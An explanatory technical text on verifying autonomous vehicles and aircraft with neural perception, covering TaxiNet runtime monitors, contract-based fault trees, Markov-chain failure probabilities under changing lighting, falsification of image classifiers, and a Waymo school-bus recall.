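An aircraft is taxiing along a centre line. Its position is a whole number from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and at −3 or 3 it has left the taxiway. In each cycle a network reports "left", "centre" or "right". The controller moves the aircraft one step away from the reported side, or keeps it in place if the report is "centre". The table shows where each report takes it:

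| True position | After "left" | After "centre" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | Off the taxiway |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Off the taxiway | 2 | 1 |

The shortest failure from the centre is three wrong-side reports in a row. For instance, three reports of "left" take the aircraft to 1, then 2, then 3. There are infinitely many longer failures, because the network can add any number of "centre" reports or pairs of reports that cancel out.

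Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted an algorithm from 2002 that covers all such failures at once:

1. Combine the model of the known part with the safety property, so that every violation leads to an error state. Hide all events that do not pass between the known part and the learned component, such as steering commands.
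2. Work backwards from the error state. If the known part can reach it without a further report from the learned component, treat the earlier state as an error too.
3. Merge states that the visible events cannot distinguish. If one of the merged states is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
4. Add a harmless extra state for events that the known part never produces, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
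5. Delete the error state and every report that leads to it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

In the example, once the network reports "left" at position 2, no later report can stop the aircraft from moving off the taxiway. The second step therefore treats the moment after this report as an error. Position 2 itself is not an error, because the network can still report "centre" or "right". The same reasoning applies at −2. The third step changes nothing if the true position is visible, and the fourth covers impossible events such as a jump from −2 to 2.

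The weakest assumption therefore forbids only a wrong-side report at −2 or 2. It allows 13 of the 15 combinations of position and report, although only five of them are correct.

The second step of the older algorithm worked backwards only through hidden events. Păsăreanu and colleagues changed it to also work backwards through changes in the true position, because a network can avoid a harmful report but can't prevent an accident by rejecting the aircraft's true position.

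The weakest assumption is not always the easiest for a network to satisfy. It allows errors near the centre line but requires reliability at the edge of the taxiway, where engineers may have collected few training images. Engineers could instead forbid wrong-side reports at −1 and 1. An aircraft that starts at the centre would then never reach −2 or 2, so its network would not have to handle images from there. This assumption is stronger, since it rules out some harmless sequences, but it may be a better target for training.

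### A monitor that cannot see the true position

Engineers can also use the assumption in a runtime monitor, which checks each report while the aircraft is moving and stops the aircraft before it acts on a forbidden one. But to detect a wrong-side report at position 2, the monitor needs the aircraft's true position, and the aircraft has a camera network because it lacks this information.

If no other sensor can supply the position, engineers can build the assumption from the reports alone. The third step of the algorithm then merges all the positions that are possible after the same reports. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding information this way can make the assumption stricter but never more permissive.

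How much stricter the monitor must be depends on how well the reports determine the position. If the aircraft starts at 0 and every step is exact, the monitor doesn't have to be any stricter, because it can calculate the position by subtracting the number of "right" reports from the number of "left" reports. It stops the aircraft before the difference reaches 3 or −3. If the aircraft may start anywhere from −1 to 1, the monitor has to stop it before the difference reaches 2 or −2.

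Suppose a gust can also push the aircraft one step to either side each cycle. After one report, the monitor has to allow for three possible positions, and after two reports, five. A third report would make it seven, at least one of which is off the taxiway whatever the report. The monitor must therefore stop the aircraft no later than the third cycle. A monitor with access to the true position would let it continue indefinitely, as long as the network was right at −2 and 2 and did not report the wrong side at −1 or 1.

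### The taxiing study

Păsăreanu and her colleagues at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing applied the method to an experimental taxiing system. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and head within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

The simplest model divides both the distance and the heading into left, middle and right, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller turns left, turns right or goes straight. The researchers first checked that the aircraft never breaks either limit if the network is always correct. This separates errors in the controller from errors in perception. They then let the network output anything.

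In this model, two wrong reports are enough for a failure. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and the network reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, and the aircraft moves to the right side, heading right. If the network then reports that the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller keeps its current heading and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

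After the first of these errors, three of the nine possible reports are still safe. One is "in the middle, heading right", which is wrong but makes the controller turn left as it should. The researchers extract such rules automatically, as a list of acceptable outputs for each true state. Engineers can use these lists to test a network on single labelled images, and Boeing uses them to help write requirements for the network. The aircraft can reach seven combinations of distance and heading, each with nine possible reports. The assumption allows 39 of the resulting 63 pairs, although only seven are correct.

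The researchers also divided the distance more finely, while keeping three intervals for the heading:

| Distance intervals | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

These assumptions use only the network's reports and are small enough to run as monitors. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation, because the network is not in the model. But the computing time grows quickly as the aircraft model becomes finer.

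The number of states in the assumption is always two less than the number of combinations of distance and heading, because the modelled aircraft starts from a known state and moves in exact steps. The monitor can therefore work out the aircraft's true state from the reports, as in the first version of the example above, which would make a camera almost unnecessary. On a real taxiway, wind and slipping tyres would gradually make the calculated position wrong, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

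To find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, the researchers added the measured error rates of two versions of TaxiNet to the model. A model checker confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit. For both versions, the probability of a stop approached 1 as the run became longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. The monitor has access to the modelled aircraft's true state, so it stops only runs that would otherwise break a limit on the next move. Either version would therefore almost certainly fail eventually without a monitor.

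The monitor's guarantee also requires a safe way to stop. Halting an aircraft is safe on an empty taxiway but may not be on an active runway. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, favours monitors for perception components that engineers cannot fully verify. It adds that these monitors are valid only if the system correctly translates physical states and network outputs into the events they check. For TaxiNet, this translation includes dividing distances and angles into intervals.

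The researchers left systems with several learned components, such as a camera and a lidar, to future work. A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), takes rules from the network and uses them as additional runtime guards. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) combines the failure probability bounds of successive scenarios.

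### Proving that a network meets its requirement

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. A proof is possible for a small network that receives a few numbers instead of images. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) combines such a proof with a proof about the rest of the system.

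In their main example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. In each step, the network receives the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀ and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. The requirement is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25

In other words, the network must stay within 1.25 of the ideal command, s₀ − 2s₁. Let d be its deviation from this command, e₁ and e₀ the errors in the two readings, and g the next change in the wind. Substituting these into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity, and the car's next position is

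d + g + e₀ − 2e₁

This is always less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3 units from the centre of the road. The next reading is therefore within 3.25 units, so the requirement applies again, and the same argument covers every later step. The car never leaves the road, however long it drives, whereas most reachability tools can prove safety only for a limited period.

The argument works for any function that meets the requirement, so engineers can replace the network without redoing the argument. They only have to check that the new network satisfies the inequality, which an automatic verification program can do. Daggitt and colleagues write the requirement once, in a language called Vehicle, and translate it for the network verifier and for four theorem provers (programs that check mathematical proofs), so that both halves of the proof use the same requirement. They also proved that a medical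 device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

In this approach, someone has to find the requirement by hand. It must be an inequality loose enough for a network to satisfy and strict enough for the proof to work. The taxiing study derives its requirement automatically.

### Searching for network errors only where they matter

If a proof about the network is out of reach, engineers can still use the closed loop to decide which images to test. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, start with two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong:

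1. Simulate the system with the always-right classifier and record the starting conditions from which it is safe.
2. Do the same with the always-wrong classifier.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe with the first classifier but unsafe with the second. The researchers call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for images from this region that the real network gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images to see whether the errors lead to a violation.

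Suppose the invented car is travelling at 14 m/s on a wet road and its radar has failed. The car can stop from any gap above 24.5 metres if the network is always right, but it never stops if the network is always wrong. Testers therefore need only images of pedestrians more than 24.5 metres away, because at shorter distances the car would hit the pedestrian even if the network were right. If the radar works, the outcome is the same whether the network is right or wrong, so the network's failure to detect a pedestrian cannot cause a collision.

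The researchers tested the method on a simulated emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. There are far too many possible 1000 by 600 pixel images to search, so the researchers varied only three features of a desert road scene: the vehicle's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet was more likely to miss the vehicle when it was in the middle of the road than when it was in either lane.

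The table shows six starting conditions from the region of uncertainty with a misclassified image. A negative robustness score means a collision:

| Speed | Distance | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 |

Half of these errors were harmless, which testing the network alone would not have shown. When the researchers moved the vehicle to the side of the road in the second case, AlexNet recognised it and the score rose to 9.1. This collision therefore depended on the vehicle's position as well as the speed and distance. A second classifier, Inception-v3, had an isolated error at about 5 metres, which made no difference because the system does not use the classifier at that range.

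In another simulator, the researchers trained a small network to recognise cows on the road. It classified 95 percent of the validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks are old and the scenes very simple. The method can still save testers a great deal of work. The researchers suggest it could even support a proof of safety if engineers had a verifier for the two simplified systems and a way to cover the whole region of uncertainty.

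Another weakness is that an always-wrong network isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. Suppose the invented car pulls over if its network misses several parked cars that the radar has detected. An always-wrong network makes the car pull over long before it meets a pedestrian. Both imaginary networks are then safe, so the region of uncertainty is empty. But a network that recognises parked cars and misses a pedestrian in low sun can still cause a collision if the radar is too degraded to detect a person. A stand-in that can output anything would reveal this failure.

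### Contracts as basic events

Requirements on unspecified parts can also go into a fault tree. In *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues represent each component by a contract, made up of an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. The method needs no model of how the component works inside.

Each contract has two yes-or-no failure variables, one for a broken guarantee and one for a broken assumption. If a component's guarantee variable is "no", the component satisfies its guarantee as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption. If it is "yes", the component may do anything, like the unrestricted stand-in. A solver then finds the smallest sets of failure variables that, when "yes", allow the whole system to break its guarantee, using the kind of enumeration described for minimal cut sets. Repeating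 this for each subsystem produces a fault tree with the same structure as the design.

The researchers tested the method on an aircraft's wheel brakes, which have normal, alternate and emergency systems. The solver found two ways to lose all braking. Either all three systems fail, or the power supply fails along with the emergency system, the only one that works without power.

The results can be pessimistic, because a contract leaves out anything useful that a component does beyond its guarantee. Even if the normal brakes worked without power, the analysis would list the loss of power as dangerous. Bozzano and colleagues prove that the method never misses a real cut set, but it may add false ones. In return, the method took 1.8 seconds to analyze a version of the brakes with 29 possible faults and 3,316 minimal cut sets, while an analysis of the complete model took 582 seconds.

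The wording of the contracts also affects the result. In an early version, the contract for each of the two brake control units required it either to send the brake command or to report itself as invalid. A unit that broke this contract could report itself as valid and never brake, so each unit appeared to be a single point of failure. The researchers solved this by writing separate contracts for braking and for monitoring.

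For a learned component, the weakest assumption is a natural contract. In the invented car's fault tree, the event "the camera network misses the pedestrian" can now mean "the network reports nothing in the first 15 images" on a dry road. A contract that required a report in every image would be far too strict. A network that missed one image in ten, independently, would break that stricter contract in about four encounters out of five, but would almost never miss 15 images in a row. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2025) adapt fault trees for AI-based driving so that a node can represent a pattern of errors over time. Their method, MoSAFE, derives the hazardous patterns from models of the system and the driving scenario.

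*Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool, developed for NASA, that adds contracts and faults to the models aircraft engineers already use for design. The tool uses the contracts to determine how one component's fault affects the others, and lists all minimal combinations of faults that violate a safety property. Engineers can limit the search to a maximum number of simultaneous faults or to combinations above a chosen probability. As with xSAP, they have to enter common causes separately.

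### Components as unknown functions

Engineers can assume even less about a component than they would with a contract. If they model it as an uninterpreted function, they assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues use such functions in *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Redundancy Architectures via Boolean Fault Propagation* to analyse systems that run several copies of a component and take a majority vote.

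The basic method compares two copies of the whole system, one that works normally and one that may contain faults. Both copies receive the same inputs and use the same unknown functions. A solver looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of faults that can make the two copies' outputs differ.

The researchers prove that a much simpler calculation, which records only whether each signal is right or wrong, gives the same sets. A component's output can be wrong if the component is faulty or any of its inputs is wrong. A voter's output can be wrong if the voter is faulty or most of its inputs are wrong. These rules aren't too pessimistic, because an unknown function might pass on every error. In tests on 250 random systems with feedback loops, the simpler method solved 59 that the direct comparison could not, and neither could solve 66.

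Suppose the invented car runs three copies of its camera network on separate computers and acts on the majority answer. The minimal cut sets are the three pairs of copies, the voter alone, and the shared camera alone. But these sets cover only broken parts. If low sun makes the network miss the pedestrian, all three copies miss the pedestrian even though none is broken. The normal system gives the same answer, so the method finds no difference between the two and does not count this as a failure.

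Three differently trained networks might not all make the same mistake, but the proof would not apply to them because it requires that working copies always agree.

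## Unspecified components: using measured error rates

An analysis that lets the stand-in output anything gives the same result for a network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand as for one that misses half of them. Engineers can instead find out how often a system will fail by replacing the camera and the network with a probabilistic abstraction, a table of the measured frequency of each output for each true state. They cannot use this table to prove that an accident will never happen.

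### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The frequencies come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network gives each answer for each true state. Developers routinely make one when they evaluate a network. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 labelled images to make one for TaxiNet, the taxiing network. This is the part for the aircraft's heading:

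| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the probability α(s, y) that the network reports y when the true state is s. The controller's rules and the aircraft's motion then determine where each report takes the aircraft. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

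P(s, s′) = sum of α(s, y) over all reports y that lead from s to s′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The aircraft enters an error state when it breaks a limit, and it never leaves that state. If the row x lists the probabilities of the starting states, xPⁿ lists the probabilities of each state after n steps, including the probability that the aircraft has broken a limit.

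For example, suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. The measured frequencies give a probability of 0.27 that the next report makes it turn right, mostly because the network often misclassifies a straight heading as a left one. The aircraft is then right of the line and heading right. The probability that the following report makes it turn right again is 0.037, and this second turn would break the 35-degree limit. The chance of failing this way in two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 percent. Two wrong turns to the left are much less likely, because the network nearly always classifies a left heading correctly.

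This calculation treats errors in distance and heading as independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues also make. A model checker adds up all possible paths, which took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

### Why pooling bright and dark images misleads

Watson and colleagues refined this analysis in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet reported the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones, so the pooled accuracy of 70 percent is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones.

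If errors are independent as long as the light stays the same, the probability of three successive errors is 0.09³, or about 0.0007, on a bright taxiway and 0.46³, or about 0.097, on a dark one. The pooled error rate of 0.30 gives 0.027, which is 37 times too high for the bright taxiway and less than a third of the correct figure for the dark one.

The pooled figure is too low even as an average over bright and dark conditions. The three accuracies imply that about 43 percent of the images were bright. If the light stays the same for all three images, the average probability is 0.43 × 0.0007 + 0.57 × 0.097, or about 0.056, twice the pooled figure. Pooling amounts to drawing the light independently for each image, which breaks up long runs of dark images.

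The network also makes different errors in the dark. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network reported this correctly in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In the dark images, it was correct in 499 and reported a left heading in 621. These errors all make the aircraft turn right, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

### Chaining scenarios

A scenario in this method is one environmental condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, Watson and colleagues calculate two things from the Markov chain. The column b gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each safe starting state. The matrix A gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state instead. Two scenarios in a row then have

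A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

because the system either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second.

Their worked example has two safe states. A scenario fails with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. From state 1, it ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. If the same scenario occurs twice, the probability of failure from state 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

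The researchers applied this to 40 steps of taxiing. Each column of the table describes a starting condition that holds with a probability of at least 90 percent. In the remaining cases, the aircraft may start anywhere else, and the table gives the failure probability for the worst such start.

| Light in the two scenarios | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 m of the line | Starts far to the right |
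|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled, pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The order of the scenarios matters most when the aircraft may start at a bad angle near the line, probably because a bright stretch gives the controller time to correct the heading before the dark one begins. Much of the risk in bright light comes from the few bad starts. Some starting state fails at least 21.5 percent of the time (last column), so a 10 percent chance of starting there accounts for more than 2 of the 3 percentage points in the first column. An aircraft certain to start centred and straight would fail in at most about 1 percent of runs.

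For a centred start, the pooled figure of 30.7 percent is close to the roughly 33 percent obtained by averaging the all-bright and all-dark figures, weighted by their share of the images. Pooling therefore changed the overall average little here, but it hid that nearly all the danger was in the dark, which an operator could avoid by taxiing only in good light.

### When the order of scenarios is unknown

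An operator may not know in advance how often the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states that has two properties. From any start that satisfies φ, every scenario fails with a probability of at most ε, and the runs that survive satisfy φ again. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

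In the two-state example, φ can require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start has probability 0.7 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2, which gives ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low. The surviving runs satisfy φ again, so the scenario can repeat any number of times. The probability of failure over three repetitions is at most 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

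To find a suitable φ, the researchers pick a value of ε and let φ include every start from which each scenario fails with probability at most ε. A solver checks whether the surviving runs still satisfy φ. If they don't, the researchers try a larger ε.

For taxiing in bright light alone, they proved a bound with ε = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten scenarios is at most 9.6 percent. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε was 0.306, which allows a failure probability of 52 percent after two scenarios and 97 percent after ten. These bounds do not cover every start in the table above. With a mostly centred start, 55.1 percent of runs failed over two dark scenarios. This exceeds the bound of 52 percent, so that start cannot satisfy φ.

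### A race car on an unknown track

The same study includes a simulated F1Tenth car, a model racing car that estimates its position from 21 lidar distances. The scenarios are straight, left-turn and right-turn track segments. The car fails if it hits the edge or does not finish a segment within 30 steps. The controller always receives the correct segment type, and it never fails from a straight start if its position estimates are correct. The failures below therefore require perception errors or a poor start. As before, each start holds with at least 90 percent probability.

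| Four segments in order | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre | Starts on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight, straight, straight | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right, right, right, right | 6.9% | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| Left, left, left, left | 33.8% | 58.6% | 80.4% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 52.2% | 51.3% |

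Watson and colleagues conclude that the car may be acceptable on a clockwise track but needs more work before it drives anticlockwise. The last row also shows that, from a centred start, one left turn after a right turn and two straights is more dangerous than four left turns in a row. The same sequence ending in a right turn fails in only 6 percent of runs, so the first three segments cause few failures themselves, but they probably leave the car in a poor position for a left turn. A tester who measured each kind of segment only from a good start would miss this failure combination.

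For unknown tracks, the smallest usable ε was 0.74 with left turns and 0.13 without them. Even an ε of 0.13 gives a bound of 43 percent for four segments, well above the figures for the right-turn track in the table. The bounds hold within the model but can be very loose. The researchers advise readers not to take the exact probabilities too seriously, because both models greatly simplify the real systems.

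### From a safety budget to an error rate per image

Engineers can also work backwards from an allowed failure probability to the accuracy a network needs. Pai does this for the aircraft braking system, whose learned detector looks for No Entry signs and warns the crew. The fault tree allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Pai assumes that an average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

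The aircraft taxies at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s) and comes within detection range 85 metres from the sign. The pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 metres and braking at 6 m/s² another 20. This leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images. The system confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign if 7 or more detections fail. If each image has an independent miss rate p, the probability of missing the sign is

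Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. For p = 0.1 the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The budget runs out at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. On these assumptions, a network that is wrong in one image out of ten is good enough for a function that may fail only once in 5,000 uses.

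Pai also calculates how many test images would show that the network meets the requirement. Testers need 26,393 independent images to be 99.9 percent confident that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 (half the margin) of the true rate.

### When fog hides the sign in every image

The calculation gives a low failure probability because the detector has 12 chances to see the sign. Suppose fog hides the sign in all 12 images on 1 percent of approaches, and on the rest the detector has an independent 9.1 percent chance of missing the sign in each image. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the detector meets the requirement. But the system misses the sign on at least 1 percent of approaches, which is 50 times the budget. Fog that hid the sign on only one approach in 5,000 would use up the whole budget. Fog would also make the pilot, whom the system is supposed to back up, more likely to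 miss the sign.

Successive images resemble each other, so Pai assumes independence only when setting the requirements and tells testers not to assume it when verifying them. Pai also argues that the requirements are conservative enough, because random errors are an intermediate case between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong. The fog example is a counterexample to this argument for the miss rate per image. Another of Pai's requirements guards against this problem by limiting the probability of missing a sign over a whole approach. Testers have to check this requirement with real image sequences. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would give 95 percent confidence that the system is within the budget, and each approach counts once, however many images it contains.

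Work on driving also suggests that how long an error lasts matters more than the average error rate. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle had fewer collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75 percent, but higher rates did not reduce collisions further. The longest unbroken period without a detection had a much larger effect on collisions.

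One remedy is to include the cause of the errors in the Markov chain. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives each object a hidden yes-or-no state, "detectable", which tends to persist from one image to the next. Suppose that, in the invented car example, the pedestrian is undetectable 10 percent of the time, an undetectable pedestrian remains so in the next image with a probability of 0.9, and the network always detects a detectable pedestrian. If the radar is dead and the road is dry, the car crashes when the network misses the pedestrian in all of the first 15 images, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9¹⁴, or 2.3 percent. If the misses were independent with the same average rate, the probability would be 10⁻¹⁵.

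Watson and colleagues take a similar approach by keeping the light constant for 20 steps. Within a scenario, however, they assume that the condition and the aircraft's state fully determine the probability of each report. If the sign is never visible in a fog scenario, the miss rate is 1 and the calculation gives the right answer. But if "fog" covers both thick fog that always hides the sign and thin fog that never does, the miss rate is between 0 and 1, and the calculation again overestimates how much repeated images help. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated cars, allows for such differences by using a separate formula for each condition, such as rain or snow, to calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence from the errors in single images.

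Engineers can use recorded drives to test the assumption that errors within a scenario are independent. If it holds, the network should be no more likely to make an error just after another error than just after a correct report.

The same problem affects safeguards that retry with a new image. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The system then takes another image and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check rejects 17.9 percent of images, so if rejections were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A dark taxiway would still be dark in the next image, so the system might abort far more often than this.

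### What the data must represent

Measured frequencies are uncertain even when the images are independent. TaxiNet never reported a right heading in the 2,101 images with a left heading, so the Markov chain gives this error a probability of zero. The data are compatible with a probability of up to 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they left out any error that never occurred in the data. The calculation could handle only four steps within their two-hour limit.

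In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) include uncertainty about the detection probability in the model. They divide the distance to an obstacle into intervals and calculate a range for the detection probability in each. They widen each range because the probability also changes with distance within an interval. The model checker returns a range for the probability of a safe run.

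In a driving-simulator test of this method, a car that had to brake for a parked vehicle crashed in 330 of 500 runs. A model with a single measured rate for each interval never gave a range that included the true safety probability, whereas the full method did so for every interval width tested. The ranges still do not allow for fog. If the network is assumed to detect the vehicle in 85 to 95 percent of images, the model cannot represent a run in which it detects nothing. The 181,000 images also came from only 500 approaches to the same model of car, so they contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

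*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses such ranges while the system is running. The method tracks which true states are plausible given the reports so far, and blocks any action whose probability of staying safe is too low. It improved safety over earlier methods in four case studies. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges.

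A range for the error rate doesn't help if the images used to measure it differ from those the system will meet. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, calls a match between the two an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. For a probabilistic abstraction, the match has to hold separately for every state and condition. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise calculates separate error bounds for different regions of the state space, because a single bound would be too pessimistic in most of them.

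Error rates are difficult to measure at the edge of the taxiway. TaxiNet reported the aircraft's distance interval correctly in 84 percent of images from the centre line but in only 25 percent of those from the far left, where a wrong report is most dangerous. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the better results at the centre to training data in which the aircraft mostly follows the line. The test set had only 398 images from the far left, compared with 4,084 from the centre. The lighting in these images matters as much as their number, because an aircraft usually reaches the edge after a series of errors, and errors are most common in the dark. If testers photograph the edge equally often in bright and dark conditions, they will probably underestimate how often the network is wrong when an aircraft is actually there.

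## When a list of failure combinations can be called complete

A solver can prove that a list of minimal cut sets is complete for a model, as Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay did for the A320's hydraulics. For a real vehicle on real roads, the same claim depends on six premises:

1. The list of conditions includes every one that matters.
2. The engineers have divided the values of each condition finely enough.
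3. The search has covered the combinations.
4. The pass criterion captures harm.
5. The model or simulator matches reality.
6. The controller has not changed since the analysis.

An engineer who is 95 percent sure of each of six premises can be only about 74 percent sure of all six if the doubts are independent, and 70 percent sure if no two premises can be false together. It is usually better to make a narrower claim, such as "no pair of these ten conditions causes a collision in this simulator with this version of the software", and argue for the remaining premises separately.

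### How the premises fail and how to check them

The list of conditions is the hardest part to complete. The National Academies say that learned systems often operate in open worlds, where new kinds of objects appear even within the operational design domain. For example, nobody can list a type of vehicle that doesn't exist yet. The best check is to measure how often a recorded drive contains something that isn't on the list.

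Even if a list includes every condition, the tested values can be too far apart to reveal every failure. Suppose low sun blinds the invented car's camera only when the sun is between 6 and 9 degrees above the horizon. The car would pass tests at 0, 5 and 10 degrees. Testers who conclude that everything in between is safe are assuming that the network's behaviour changes smoothly, and the National Academies point out that training from examples depends on a similar assumption. Testers can check this assumption by adding tests halfway between existing ones and looking for results that differ from those on either side. Exhaustive methods avoid the assumption, but only for networks they can handle.

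A search may cover every pair of conditions and still miss a failure that depends on their order. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that in May a driverless Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the intersection ahead was clear, the taxi drove off without a signal and collided with another vehicle. A test in which the officer is hidden from the start would not reproduce this failure. Engineers can count which combinations and orders they have tested when the conditions are discrete. For continuous disturbances, the best check is to plant a known weakness and see whether the search finds it.

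The pass criterion can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run, as the disagreement between the two tests in the stunt-driving study showed. Engineers can score the same runs with two independently written criteria and examine the runs where the results differ.

The same study's simulator produced sideways accelerations that no tyre could achieve. A network that learned from a simulator's images may also do worse on real ones, so testing it in that simulator can overstate its performance. The best check is to repeat some of the simulated runs on a test track. These should include passes as well as failures, especially passes close to the boundary, because a simulator that makes the task too easy can record a pass where the real car would fail.

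### A software update and stopped school buses

Even a correct analysis goes out of date when the controller changes. Waymo describes an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

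The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. The failure required a stopped school bus, the old feature and the new prediction method, so a list that was complete on 19 August could have been incomplete a day later. Waymo did not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was learned, but retraining a network can have the same effect.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The company's own monitoring detected the first known case, which happened on 22 September, but its engineers did not identify the behaviour behind it until October. Waymo has linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. It corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. None of the cases led to a collision, so a test that checked only for collisions would have missed them all.

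Engineers can check that a change is safe by running the whole list of scenarios on the old and new versions and examining every difference. Testing the new prediction method by itself would not be enough, because its predictions could be more accurate on average and still trigger the old feature at the wrong moment.

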